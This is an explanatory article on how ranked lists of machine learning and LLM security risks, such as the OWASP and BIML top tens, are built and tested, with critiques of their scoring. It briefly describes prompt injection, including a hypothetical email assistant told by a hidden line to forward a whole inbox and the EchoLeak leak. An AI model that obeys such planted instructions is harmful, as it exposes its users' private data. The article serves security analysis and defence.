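# How rankings of the most serious machine learning security vulnerabilities are compiled and validated

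## What the lists are, who makes them and what it means to validate one

A machine learning system is software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It has the security problems of ordinary software and some of its own. An attacker can tamper with the data it learns from or feed it an input built to fool it. If the system is a large language model (LLM, the kind of model behind chatbots), an attacker can also plant instructions in the text it reads. Since 2020 several groups have published lists of these vulnerabilities, attacks or risks, usually ten, ranked by importance. The best known come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose volunteers publish security guidance.

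The order matters because nobody can defend against everything at once. A team with time for only three tests will probably test the top three risks, so a risk wrongly ranked fourth would go untested. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, say that organisations use the LLM list to decide which risks get a control (a safeguard), a test case or a line in an audit. OWASP (2024) likewise presented the list as a guide for people who have to prioritise. The University of Illinois security team starts its reviews of LLM code with a set of questions that were inspired by an early edition of the OWASP list, according to the university's *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions*.

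Not everyone at OWASP wants people to rely on the lists that heavily. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, the front page of a sister project called the AI Exchange, describes a top 10 as "more for awareness" and warns that the LLM list is deliberately incomplete. Roughly the right ten entries are enough for awareness, but setting a budget also requires the right order, which is a much stronger claim to check.

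### Vulnerability, attack, risk, incident

A company might use an LLM-based email assistant that reads incoming messages and can send replies. The vulnerability is that the model cannot reliably tell its owner's instructions from those a stranger has written in a message. In an attack, someone exploits this weakness, for example by sending a message with a hidden line telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox. The risk combines how likely such a harm is with how bad it would be, so it is high for a law firm and low for a firm whose assistant sees only newsletters. An incident is a recorded event, such as a company reporting that an attacker got its mail, or a researcher trying the attack on a test account and publishing the flaw. The databases include both kinds, so a count of incidents is not a count of successful attacks.

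*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites a real example of this sort of flaw, EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant silently leak data.

The lists mix attacks, vulnerabilities, incidents and risks. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain problems, data or model poisoning, unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources), misinformation, hidden context exposure (leaks of the instructions an application gives its model), weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many applications store text for the model to look up), and improper output handling. OWASP calls all ten risks, but prompt injection is also an attack, and improper output handling is also a vulnerability,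 since the application trusts what the model produces without checking it. Sensitive information disclosure is the kind of event an incident report describes.

This makes the order harder to check. The email theft above fits at least three entries. The attacker got in through prompt injection, the assistant could send the mail because of excessive agency (more permissions than the job needs), and the result was sensitive information disclosure. Anyone counting incidents by entry needs a rule for where to count the theft, and that rule affects the ranking.

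Some entries involve no attacker. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divides its ten risks into those from an attacker's deliberate actions and those from design flaws that well-meaning engineers introduce. Overfitting, number eight on the list, is a design flaw in which the model memorises its training data and then does badly on anything new.

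### The main types of attack

Six attacks recur across the lists.

- Evasion means altering a model's input so that it gives a wrong output. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, mention stop signs that vision systems took for speed limit signs.
- Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves.
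- Model theft means copying someone else's model, either by taking its files or by querying it until the answers suffice to build an imitation.
- Membership inference means working out from a model's answers whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data.
- A supply chain attack compromises something the builder took from elsewhere, such as a ready-made model, a dataset or a software library.
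- Prompt injection is text or other input that makes an LLM follow an attacker's instructions, whether the attacker types it in directly or leaves it in a document that the model will later read.

Lists often use different names for the same attack. Evasion appears as "adversarial examples" in McGraw and colleagues' list of ten and as "input manipulation attack" in OWASP's draft list for machine learning, while Vassilev and colleagues list model theft as "model extraction". Anyone comparing two lists must first match the entries by meaning, and some entries have no match.

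### Who publishes ranked lists

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small research group headed by the software security specialist Gary McGraw, published the 2020 list. Its four authors examined a generic machine learning system, wrote down 78 risks and picked the ten they believed were worst. BIML repeated the exercise for LLMs in January 2024, listing 81 risks and again picking ten. Recursive pollution ranks first on the LLM list, according to Duo's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’*. It happens when an LLM's bad output gets into the data that later models train on.

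OWASP has three lists. The one for machine learning in general dates from 2023, and OWASP describes it as a draft that is still changing. The flagship list covers LLMs. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* dates the list's early versions to May and October 2023, and OWASP (2026) dates the current edition to 3 August 2026. The newest list covers agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions through tools such as email or a code interpreter. OWASP (2025) released it in December 2025 under the label "for 2026". The LLM list's 2025 edition also came out before the year in its title, in November 2024, so that year doesn't reliably show what the compilers could have known.

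| List | Published | Scope | Basis of the order | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGraw and colleagues, BIML top ten | January 2020 | Machine learning systems in general | Four authors' judgement, from 78 risks | Adversarial examples |
| BIML top ten for LLMs | January 2024 | Large language models | BIML analysts' judgement, from 81 risks | Recursive pollution |
| OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10 | 2023, draft | Machine learning systems, including problems with no attacker | Judgement of the authors and contributors | Input manipulation |
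| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, first edition | 2023 | Applications built on LLMs | Practitioners' consensus | Prompt injection |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025 | November 2024 | LLM and generative AI applications | Brainstorming, votes and feedback | Prompt injection |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 | August 2026 | Applications built on LLMs | Expert vote blended with incident data | Prompt injection |
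| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | December 2025 | AI agents | Input from over 100 contributors, with expert review | Agent goal hijack |

Companies that sell AI security products, including HiddenLayer, Lakera and Palo Alto Networks, sponsor the OWASP work on LLMs. They have a commercial interest in which problems the lists include.

### Taxonomies, which sort attacks without ranking them

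Two other reference works that often appear alongside the ranked lists are taxonomies. They classify attacks, and users must judge for themselves which are most important. Readers sometimes mistake these taxonomies for rankings.

ATLAS is maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit that also maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. MITRE describes ATLAS as a living knowledge base of what adversaries do, drawn from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams (people who attack a system to test it). It is a matrix with the attacker's goals, called tactics, as headings and the techniques for reaching them underneath. ATLAS gets longer as the field grows, whereas a ranked list stays at ten entries. It had 66 techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and roughly 101 by the May 2026 release, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, a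 glossary entry by the training company CyberDefenders. MITRE (2026) reported that same month that it had moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

ATLAS comes closest to ranking its techniques in a field called technique maturity, which grades the evidence for each one. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. These grades don't measure severity, since a well-documented attack may still do little harm.

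The other taxonomy is the work by Vassilev and colleagues mentioned earlier, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025 as AI 100-2. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Each attack has a numbered identifier, but the numbers don't indicate rank. Prompt injection is NISTAML.018 and appears under four headings, because an attacker can use it to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output, extract private data or misuse the system.

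Vassilev and colleagues define risk much as the list makers do, by the degree of threat and the severity of the outcome. They do not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends heavily on the context and the application. Similar reasoning applies to any universal top ten, since the most serious problem for a hospital may differ from that for a bank. Their taxonomy also leaves out failures that involve no adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, so it does not count overfitting as a risk in its own right. The list makers use the taxonomies as cross-references, and OWASP's 2026 edition maps its entries to NIST, ATLAS and CWE, a numbered catalogue of software weakness types.

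### Four tests of a ranking

People in the field use "validated" loosely. When OWASP (2025) announced the agentic list, Hyrum Anderson of Cisco called it a "thoroughly validated foundation". He was referring to expert review, and he sat on the review board. When OWASP (2026) announced the new LLM list, its founder, Steve Wilson, spoke of testing the community's expertise against thousands of real incidents. Because these are different kinds of validation, it helps to separate four questions.

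One test of a ranking is whether another group reaches the same order. BIML put recursive pollution first in January 2024, a few months after OWASP's contributors had put prompt injection first. They differed partly because BIML studied how companies build the models and OWASP's contributors studied the applications on top. A disagreement counts against a ranking only if both groups were answering the same question. Agreement also needs careful reading, because some of the consensus comes from the same people working on more than one project. Anderson and Apostol Vassilev, who both co-wrote the NIST taxonomy, reviewed the agentic list, and Rob van der Veer founded the AI Exchange and is a lead author of the machine learning draft.

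One way to validate a ranking is to compare it with evidence that the rankers did not produce. Lambros and Wilson reason that a risk common in the field should appear in public incident records, but they found only weak agreement between such records and the 2026 vote. Some of their records came from the database of CVEs, public identifiers that each mark one specific flaw in one product. Incident counts measure frequency at best, and risk also includes severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes one such mismatch. Counts cannot show whether the voters are wrong about prompt injection or think that its rare successes are very bad.

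One way to validate a list is to test whether its order predicts later incidents. Security managers should care about this test most, because they have to budget for attacks that haven't happened yet. It requires a list fixed in advance and incidents collected afterwards. Lambros and Wilson used incidents already on record when they ran their analysis, so they did not test prediction. There is also little time to collect incidents between editions. The October 2023 version of the LLM list was followed by a new one after 13 months, and the 2026 edition came 21 months after that. Even a good list can look mistaken if companies read that prompt injection is the worst problem and defend against it, because incidents then fall.

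One way to validate a ranking is to change the method and see whether the order stays the same. Compilers must choose how to average the votes, how much weight to give the incident data and which software sorts the incidents into categories, and reasonable people could choose differently. If a different choice moves the third entry to eighth place, its original rank meant very little. Lambros and Wilson ran checks of this kind, and two ways of combining the votes with the incidents put different entries first. A ranking that passes this test can still be biased, because recalculating from the same biased votes does not remove the bias.

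### Measuring how closely two orders agree

All four tests compare one order with another, usually with rank correlation, a number from −1 (one order is the reverse of the other) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (the same order). Here is an invented example with five attacks, ranked once by experts and once by number of incidents.

| Attack | Experts' rank | Incident rank | Difference | Difference squared |
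|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Supply chain attack | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Model theft | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Membership inference | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's rho, the commonest version, starts from the squared differences, which add up to 10 here. With *n* items and no ties, the formula is

rho = 1 − (6 × sum of squared differences) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)).

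For five items the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120, so rho = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5.

Kendall's tau is calculated from pairs of items instead. Five items make ten pairs. The experts and the incident counts put seven of those pairs in the same order and three in opposite orders: data poisoning and supply chain attack, data poisoning and model theft, and prompt injection and supply chain attack. Tau is the difference divided by the total, (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. The two measures usually give somewhat different values for the same rankings, so their values are not directly comparable.

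Even a fairly high correlation between two top-ten lists can be luck, because ten items are a small sample. The problem is worse with five items, which have only 120 possible orders. Of these, 27 would have a rho of 0.5 or higher with the experts' list, so a random order would do that well more than one time in five. With ten items, rho still has to reach about 0.56 before a random order would match it less than one time in twenty.

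Rho also gives every position equal weight. Swapping the first and second entries in a list of ten lowers it from 1 to 0.988, and so does swapping the ninth and tenth. But for a team that can test only one vulnerability, only the first swap changes which one it would test.

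## Rankings made by small groups of analysts

The easiest way to rank machine learning's security problems is to have a few knowledgeable people study a system and pick the worst ones. Four analysts at BIML did this in 2020, and three lead authors at OWASP did much the same in 2023 with a few contributors. Neither group describes a vote or a count of incidents, so the quality of the lists depends on the analysts' reasoning.

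### Nine components and 78 risks

McGraw and colleagues call their method architectural risk analysis. The analyst studies a system's design, asks what could go wrong in each part, and suggests safeguards while engineers can still change the design. The analyst pays much less attention to bugs in particular lines of code. McGraw and colleagues had watched ordinary software security start with a focus on bugs some 25 years earlier. Hackers exposed one bug after another, companies fixed each one as it appeared, and hardly anyone worked on the underlying bad engineering. By 2020 the press was covering attacks on machine learning with the same excitement, and McGraw and colleagues wanted the field to skip the phase of fixing bugs one at a time.

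They first diagrammed a generic machine learning system with nine components. They then matched the diagram to the neural network behind Google Translate to show that real systems fit it.

| Component | In Google's translation system |
|---|---|
| 1. Raw data in the world | Wikipedia articles, news sites and other text |
| 2. Dataset assembly | Pairing sentences across two languages and splitting words into pieces |
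| 3. Datasets | A training set and a test set |
| 4. Learning algorithm | A network that reads one language and writes another |
| 5. Evaluation | Checking translations against a standard quality score until it settles |
| 6. Inputs | Sentences to translate |
| 7. Model | Millions of learned parameters |
| 8. Inference algorithm | The Google Translate service, which runs the model |
| 9. Outputs | Translated sentences |

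Next they went through the components and listed what could go wrong in each. They listed 13 risks for raw data. For instance, an attacker might blind the sensor that supplies the data, or someone might use privacy law to demand the deletion of records that a model has already been trained on. They listed 11 risks for the learning algorithm, although they thought it far less dangerous than the data, so the number of risks in a component is a poor measure of how serious they are.

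The analysts ranked the risks within each component and labeled each one. For example, "Raw:8:looping" is the eighth risk for raw data, in which a model's output ends up back in its own training data. Some risks also come with a control, which for looping is to search the data for such loops and avoid them.

### How 78 risks became ten

To choose the top ten, the authors "considered the system as a whole" and picked the risks they believed were worst. They gave no scores. The short text under each entry explains the risk without explaining why it belongs above the next one. In order, the ten are:

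1. **Adversarial examples.** The attacker's changes to the input are often tiny.
2. **Data poisoning.** The authors tell engineers to ask what fraction of the training data an attacker could control.
3. **Online system manipulation.** Some systems, called online, keep learning while people use them, so an attacker can slowly retrain one by feeding it chosen inputs.
4. **Transfer learning attack.** Many builders start from somebody else's trained model and adapt it. If an attacker has compromised that base model, the new system may inherit the attacker's behaviour.
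5. **Data confidentiality.** Training builds sensitive data into the model, and an attacker may be able to extract it.
6. **Data trustworthiness.** The data come from an unsuitable or unreliable source, such as a faulty sensor.
7. **Reproducibility.** Researchers describe their results so poorly that nobody can repeat them, and mistakes go unnoticed.
8. **Overfitting.** The model memorises its training data.
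9. **Encoding integrity.** The way engineers filter and represent the data misleads the model. If all the dog photos are high-resolution stock pictures and all the cat photos are internet memes, the model may learn to tell the files apart instead of the animals.
10. **Output integrity.** An attacker gets between the model and the people who use its answers, and changes the answers.

The seventh and eighth entries need no attacker. The analysts included them because they believe that an unreliable system cannot be secure, and because attackers can exploit honest mistakes.

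The authors ranked adversarial examples first but wrote that coverage of them "might be disproportionately large" and might be crowding out other important risks. They added that the attacks were "very much real". A sceptic could reasonably suspect that adversarial examples came first because they were widely discussed. Readers cannot check this because the authors gave no scores or incident counts.

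Third place is also hard to interpret. According to the paper, most common machine learning systems are offline, meaning that the builder trains them once and then freezes them. Nobody can retrain a frozen system through its inputs, so the third-ranked risk doesn't apply to most common systems. It may still deserve its place if the damage to online systems is severe enough, but a bank with a frozen fraud detector can disregard it.

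The ranking also depends on how the authors divided up the risks. The top ten refers to 16 of the 78 labels because some entries combine several. Online system manipulation, for example, combines one risk from the datasets, one from the learning algorithm and one from the inference algorithm. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday*, a reviewer complained that the 78 overlap. He expected the confidentiality of raw data to include how a company stores it, but the two have separate labels. He also found that the list mixes attacks, failures and the consequences of failures. If the authors had merged more or fewer of the risks, the top ten might have been different.

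The reviewer considered these problems challenges rather than fatal flaws. He thought the document worked better as an analysis to learn from than as a tool to apply, and he pointed out that its usefulness could be tested by giving it to engineers and seeing how well they can use it.

### The same method applied to language models

*Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024) credits BIML's 2024 analysis of LLMs to McGraw, Harold Figueroa, Richie Bonett and Katie McMahon, a former vice president of the music recognition company Shazam. Three of the four also wrote the 2020 analysis, so the two lists are not independent opinions. According to Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024), the team started from the earlier 78 risks and ended with 81.

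The biggest change was in who controls the system. The 2020 analysis assumed an engineer who builds all nine components. Most companies that use an LLM buy or rent a finished one, and in Decipher's *Q&A*, McGraw says that four of the nine components are now hidden in the seller's "black box": dataset assembly, the datasets, the learning algorithm and evaluation. The seller decides what data to train on and when the model is good enough, and the customer has to accept the consequences of decisions it can't see.

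BIML counted 23 of the 81 risks (28%) as inside the black box, where customers can do little about them. According to the report's summary, reproduced in jmason.ie's *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024), customers also have no useful measurements for comparing models. BIML therefore called for regulation of the companies that build the models. McGraw and Farrow add that the report includes a suggestion for regulators under each of the 23 risks.

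The top of the list changed completely between 2020 and 2024. Recursive pollution, first in 2024, is very close to the "looping" risk of 2020, which ranked eighth among the 13 raw data risks and did not make the top ten. Between the two lists, LLMs started filling the internet with text, and companies were scraping it to train the next models. McGraw told Farrow that any scrape made after 2021 was "pretty suspect".

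A model trained on a large body of text learns the common patterns best and tends to lose the rare ones. If its output becomes training data for the next model, the rare patterns are scarcer still, and each round removes more of them, while errors that are common enough survive. Decipher quotes McGraw's example of medicine, where the subtle material that specialists argue about disappears.

Data debt ranked second. The builders collected more text than anyone can check, so the model has learned from whatever nonsense and poisoned data it contained. The BIML press release reprinted in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024) also calls these the two biggest risks. McGraw went on to discuss four other risks with Farrow: improper use (such as relying on a word predictor for medical decisions), prompt manipulation, data ownership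 and encoding integrity, which had ranked ninth in 2020.

McGraw also described a new kind of reproducibility problem. A scientist who wants to know whether one set of training data is safer than another would have to train a model on each and compare the models. He put the cost of training both at over $100 million, so nobody runs the experiment.

The top two entries in BIML's ranking are problems that need no attacker. McGraw explains that trying known attacks cannot show that a system is secure, because if they all fail, the tester has learned only that those attacks fail. BIML therefore looks for the weaknesses that make attacks possible, and its ranking is closer to a ranking of causes than of attacks. That makes sense for a company building a model, but the ranking is less useful to a company renting one, since the top two entries describe decisions that somebody else made years ago.

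### OWASP's list for machine learning

OWASP's first attempt at a machine learning list was the Top 5 Machine Learning Risks, a project it introduced in September 2017. According to OWASP, the team met in February and March 2018 and planned to publish a list every year. Each year it would write a draft, collect responses from the community, validate the draft at a security conference and then release the final list. The archived project page lists no risks.

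The OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10, whose lead authors are Shain Singh, Sagar Bhure and Rob van der Veer, is at version 0.3. OWASP still labelled the list a draft in July 2026, three years after it appeared, so a company that plans its testing around it is relying on an unfinished document.

The draft's list starts with the same two attacks as BIML's, evasion and data poisoning. Six of BIML's ten entries have a reasonably close match in the draft. The two orderings of those six have a Spearman correlation of 0.77, which a random order would reach about one time in twenty. Singh and his co-authors may well have read BIML's earlier list, because the draft's "transfer learning attack" and "output integrity attack" have almost exactly the names BIML used. If they did, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two groups working independently.

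Each entry has a description, advice on prevention, a table of risk factors and one or two attack scenarios. Its references section is empty, so readers cannot trace the risk scores to any evidence.

### OWASP's formula for risk

The risk tables follow the layout of a better-known OWASP list, the Top 10 for web applications. In 2017 OWASP used such tables to calculate that list's order, though it has since changed the method. OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Note About Risks* (2017) gives the formula:

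risk = (exploitability + prevalence + detectability) / 3 × technical impact.

Exploitability is how easily an attacker can use the weakness, prevalence is how common it is, and detectability is how easy it is to find. Technical impact is the harm to the system. Analysts score each factor from 1 (low) to 3 (high). They average the first three scores to estimate likelihood, then multiply that average by the technical impact score, which gives a result between 1 and 9.

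OWASP's example is security misconfiguration, which covers mistakes such as leaving a default password unchanged. It scored 3 each for exploitability, prevalence and detectability, and 2 for technical impact. The likelihood is (3 + 3 + 3)/3 = 3.0, and the risk is 3.0 × 2 = 6.0. If misconfiguration were rare, with a prevalence of 1, the likelihood would fall to 2.33 and the risk to 4.67.

Several organisations supplied figures for the scores on how often they found each weakness, and OWASP worked out the other three factors by analysing CVEs. The scores left out how likely anyone is to attack a given company and what an attack would cost the business, which readers had to judge for themselves.

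### Applying the formula to the machine learning list

In the machine learning draft, OWASP scores exploitability, detectability and technical impact from 1 to 5 and gives no prevalence. The nearest equivalent of the 2017 formula is therefore

score = (exploitability + detectability) / 2 × technical impact.

For supply chain attacks this is (5 + 5)/2 × 4 = 20, and for data poisoning it is (3 + 2)/2 × 4 = 10. OWASP published only the separate scores, so the totals below are this reference's own calculation.

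| Entry in the draft | Exploitability | Detectability | Technical impact | Score | Place by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Input manipulation | 5 | 3 | 5 | 20 | 1= |
| 2. Data poisoning | 3 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 3. Model inversion | 4 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 7= |
| 4. Membership inference | 4 | 3 | 4 | 14 | 5= |
| 5. Model theft | 4 | 3 | 4 | 14 | 5= |
| 6. Supply chain attacks | 5 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 1= |
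| 7. Transfer learning attack | 5 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| 8. Model skewing | 5 | 2 | 5 | 17.5 | 3 |
| 9. Output integrity attack | 5 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 7= |
| 10. Model poisoning | 5 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 7= |

(Model inversion means reconstructing private information from a model's answers. In model skewing the attacker shifts the balance of the training data, for instance by sending false feedback, and in model poisoning the attacker alters the model's parameters.)

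The scores hardly match the published order. Data poisoning is second on the list but has the lowest score, and supply chain attacks are sixth but tie for the highest score. Allowing for ties, the Spearman correlation between the two orders is only about 0.07. The authors must have ordered the list on some other basis, or changed the scores without reordering the list.

Replacing the published order with one based on these scores would be a mistake, because the scores also have serious problems. OWASP warns under every table that it is a sample for one scenario. In the data poisoning scenario, an attacker corrupts a spam filter by breaking into the company's data storage or bribing the people who label the emails. In the supply chain scenario, the attacker uploads a tampered-with version of a popular software package and waits for someone to install it. The supply chain attack is easier.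 But an attacker who poisons a public web page that a company later scrapes doesn't need to break in, and a table for that scenario would probably have a higher exploitability score.

The "technical impact" column is worse. Input manipulation, the transfer learning attack and model skewing all score 5, and in each case the stated reason is how much expertise the attack requires, which has nothing to do with how much harm it does. If anything, difficulty should lower the risk. The same three entries also score 5 for exploitability, labelled "easy", which contradicts the statement that the transfer learning attack requires a high level of technical expertise.

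In the 2017 formula, a higher detectability score means more risk, which makes sense if the score measures how easily an attacker can find the weakness. But the machine learning ranking uses it at least twice for how easily the victim can notice the attack. The transfer learning attack scores 1 because the compromised model's results may look normal. As a result, the formula wrongly rates attacks as less risky when they are harder to notice.

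Reversing the detectability scores, so that 1 becomes 5 and 5 becomes 1, changes the ranking considerably. The transfer learning attack rises from fourth to first, with a score of 25, and supply chain attacks fall from a tie for first to a tie for last, with 12. Data poisoning climbs to a tie for fifth. Input manipulation is fairly stable, moving only from a tie for first to third. Apart from that, the tables don't support any particular order, including the published one.

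Overlap between the entries adds to the confusion. Model skewing involves tampering with training data, so by most definitions it is data poisoning, yet it scores 17.5 and data poisoning scores 10. The scenario for model poisoning also includes an attacker who alters training images. Anyone who merged the three entries would have to decide which score to keep.

### A wrong definition of membership inference

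The fourth entry in OWASP's draft has a more basic fault. It defines membership inference as manipulating the training data so that the model exposes sensitive information, which is a kind of poisoning. In membership inference as usually understood, the attacker only studies the model's answers.

The rest of the entry does not follow that definition. The advice on prevention fits the usual meaning, since it includes measures such as adding random noise to the model's answers, which makes it harder to tell who was in the data. The scenario partly fits that meaning too. An attacker wants to know whether someone's financial record was in a training set, but tries to find out by training a model on records obtained from a financial organisation, when they could check those records directly.

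The risk table seems to describe ordinary data theft, with causes such as unsecured transmission and poor backups, so the score of 14 may belong to a different attack from the one in the entry's title. Errors like this are expected in a draft, and a second group of reviewers would probably have caught it. But a developer who read only the definition would defend against the wrong attack.

### An order taken from another list

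ethical.institute's *The MLSecOps Top 10* avoids the problem of scoring altogether. Its makers took OWASP's Top 10 for web applications and wrote a machine learning equivalent next to each entry. Broken access control, first on the web list, became unrestricted model endpoints, meaning that people can query a model they should not be able to reach. Vulnerable and outdated components, sixth on the web list, became supply chain vulnerabilities in machine learning code.

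Translating a list of web vulnerabilities into machine learning terms is a quick way to find ordinary security failures around a model, such as weak logins and poor record keeping, which are easy to overlook in a discussion of exotic attacks. The order, however, is based entirely on websites. No entry is named for evasion or data poisoning, the two attacks at the top of both BIML's 2020 list and OWASP's draft, because nothing on the web list corresponded to them.

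### Coverage, mechanism and frequency

Expert analysis is good at coverage because a team that works through all nine components is unlikely to overlook a model's outputs or the assembly of its data. BIML listed looping in 2020, when its only example was an old story about Google Translate having trained on its own translations. A ranking built from incident reports could hardly have included it. For this reason, the full list of 78 risks is arguably more valuable than the top ten. McGraw and colleagues intended the full list as the guide for analysing a specific system, and expected engineers to do that analysis themselves.

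Analysts can also explain how one problem leads to another, which a count of attacks would not reveal. One group ranks adversarial examples first and overfitting eighth, but explains that an overfitted model is easier to fool because an adversarial example needs to be only a short distance from something the model has memorised. An engineer who fixes overfitting therefore makes some progress on adversarial examples too.

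Analysts can use a diagram to show that somebody could poison a spam filter, but not to work out how often this happens, because that depends on what attackers choose to do. OWASP's 2017 formula included prevalence, based on data from outside organisations, but the machine learning draft has no such figure. Standard tests of AI systems don't supply one either. BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that benchmarks don't measure security at all, and compares the field to software security in 1998.

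Daryan Dehghanpisheh, the founder of the security company Protect AI, told Dark Reading in 2024 that there were "a whole lot of easier ways" to steal from or sabotage a model than to attack the model itself. He suggested finding a company's AI engineers on LinkedIn and tricking them by posing as someone else. If most attackers think as he does, many of the attacks that analysts rank could be technically feasible but rare.

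## Rankings made by expert votes

A list drawn up by four people depends heavily on what those four know. The volunteers behind OWASP's LLM list instead ask a much larger group to propose risks and vote on them. They have published three editions this way, though the voting procedure has changed.

### From a weekend's draft to the 2023 list

Steve Wilson, then chief product officer of the security company Contrast Security, wrote version 0.1 of the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs alone over a weekend in spring 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. Some of the raw material came from ChatGPT. Wilson explains in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, an O'Reilly book chapter, that he had been collecting papers and blog posts on LLM security and using ChatGPT to summarise them. He then showed it a few entries from OWASP's list for web applications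 and asked it to draft a top 10 for LLMs in the same format. OWASP approved the project in May.

The volunteers who joined Wilson worked to an eight-week timetable, he says in ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk*. They brainstormed for a month and wrote up 43 threats, as OWASP (2023) reported. Several rounds of voting cut the 43 to ten, and a sub-team scrutinised each one. OWASP (2023) also published version 0.5 as a preview and asked outsiders for feedback. Version 1.0 came out in August and a revision in October.

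OWASP credits the 2023 list to nearly 500 experts, of whom over 125 were active contributors, but neither figure is the number of people who voted.

### Thirty-four candidates for the 2025 list

For the next edition, OWASP (2024) planned a longer process. It asked people to vote on the old entries, called for new ones, and then held two more votes with a round of merging in between. The work ran about seven weeks late.

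| Stage | Dates in 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals for new entries | 15 May to 15 June | 34 candidates |
| First vote on the candidates | 16 to 30 June | Agents and leaked system prompts gain support |
| Merging and selection | July to early October | 12 candidates |
| Final vote | Closed 15 October | Ten entries |
| Release candidate | Early November | Feedback on errors and formatting |
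| Publication | 19 November | The 2025 list |

The 34 candidates that OWASP (2024) listed in its June newsletter amounted to fewer than 34 separate risks. Three were proposals to rewrite existing entries. "Unrestricted resource consumption" and "resource exhaustion" were nearly the same, and two candidates dealt with leaks of the system prompt (the instructions an application gives its model). Five more concerned criminals using AI, for instance to clone somebody's voice, which is a danger to the public that a developer can't fix by securing an application.

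OWASP (2024) summarised the first vote in its July newsletter and posted the raw results on GitHub, so outsiders could check the count. Voters gave prompt injection very high priority, as the organisers expected.

A small group then decided what the final voters would see. According to OWASP's *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024), by late September the core team had marked one old entry, insecure plugin design, for removal and had named leads for eight other old entries and four new candidates: retrieval-augmented generation (in which an application looks up documents for the model to read), backdoor attacks, system prompt leakage and insecure design. One volunteer, Ads Dawson, led four of these twelve. The leads wrote the text that voters would read, so a persuasive lead could help an entry even though everyone had an equal vote.

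For the final vote, OWASP (2024) asked people to choose ten of 12 candidates. Backdoor attacks and insecure design did not become entries of their own. Choosing ten is a good way to decide which two candidates to drop but a poor way to order the rest. Almost everyone who takes LLM security seriously would choose both prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, so the two would get nearly the same number of votes, and a few unusual ballots would decide which ranked higher. OWASP had planned this stage as a ranking vote, so it may also have asked for an order, but its invitation mentions only choosing ten.

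Wilson presented a release candidate and collected feedback at a meeting described in OWASP's *Episode 24* (2024). With the published edition, OWASP reported that the project had over 500 experts and more than 5,500 members. These numbers cover the whole project, including people who never voted.

### The list for agents

Two of the 34 candidates in 2024 were about agents and attracted enough interest to get their own discussion channel. John Sotiropoulos, who co-led the channel, later co-wrote the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP (2026) says its Agentic Security Initiative released that list on 10 December 2025 at a London summit with around 400 attendees.

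Expert reviewers such as Anderson and Vassilev, the two review board members who co-wrote the NIST taxonomy, are well placed to catch a bad definition, like the one for membership inference in OWASP's machine learning draft. They are less useful for checking the order. A reviewer who reads a finished list with agent goal hijack (an attacker redirecting what an agent is trying to do) in first place will probably ask whether that is reasonable, and many other orders would also have seemed reasonable. A better check would be to give the reviewers the ten entries unnumbered and see whether they rank them similarly.

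### About 29 voters in 2026

In February 2026 OWASP invited its newsletter readers to take a survey for the new LLM list. About 29 people responded, according to Lambros and Wilson. Respondents scored the importance of 20 candidates: the ten entries from 2025, six new risks, and four narrower risks that the working group folded into existing entries. The organisers turned the scores into a median rank for each candidate, which is the middle of its positions across all respondents.

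OWASP said the list came "with contributions from hundreds of AI security experts", and the project had passed 30,000 members on LinkedIn. Hundreds of people may well have helped to write and review the document, but they did not all score the candidates. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's guide to the new edition, mixes up the two groups when it describes the vote as the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

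With 29 respondents, each has about 3.4% of the vote, and five colleagues from one company would have 17%. Using the median limits how much one outlier can change a risk's score, because an extremely low score has the same effect as one slightly below the middle. The median doesn't correct for biases that respondents share, for example because they all read the same blogs.

The vote also didn't decide which ten risks appeared on the list.

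| Candidate | Place in the vote, out of 20 | Plausible range | Place on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1–2 | 1 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 | 2–7 | No entry |
| MCP tool interface exploitation | 7 | 5–9 | No entry |
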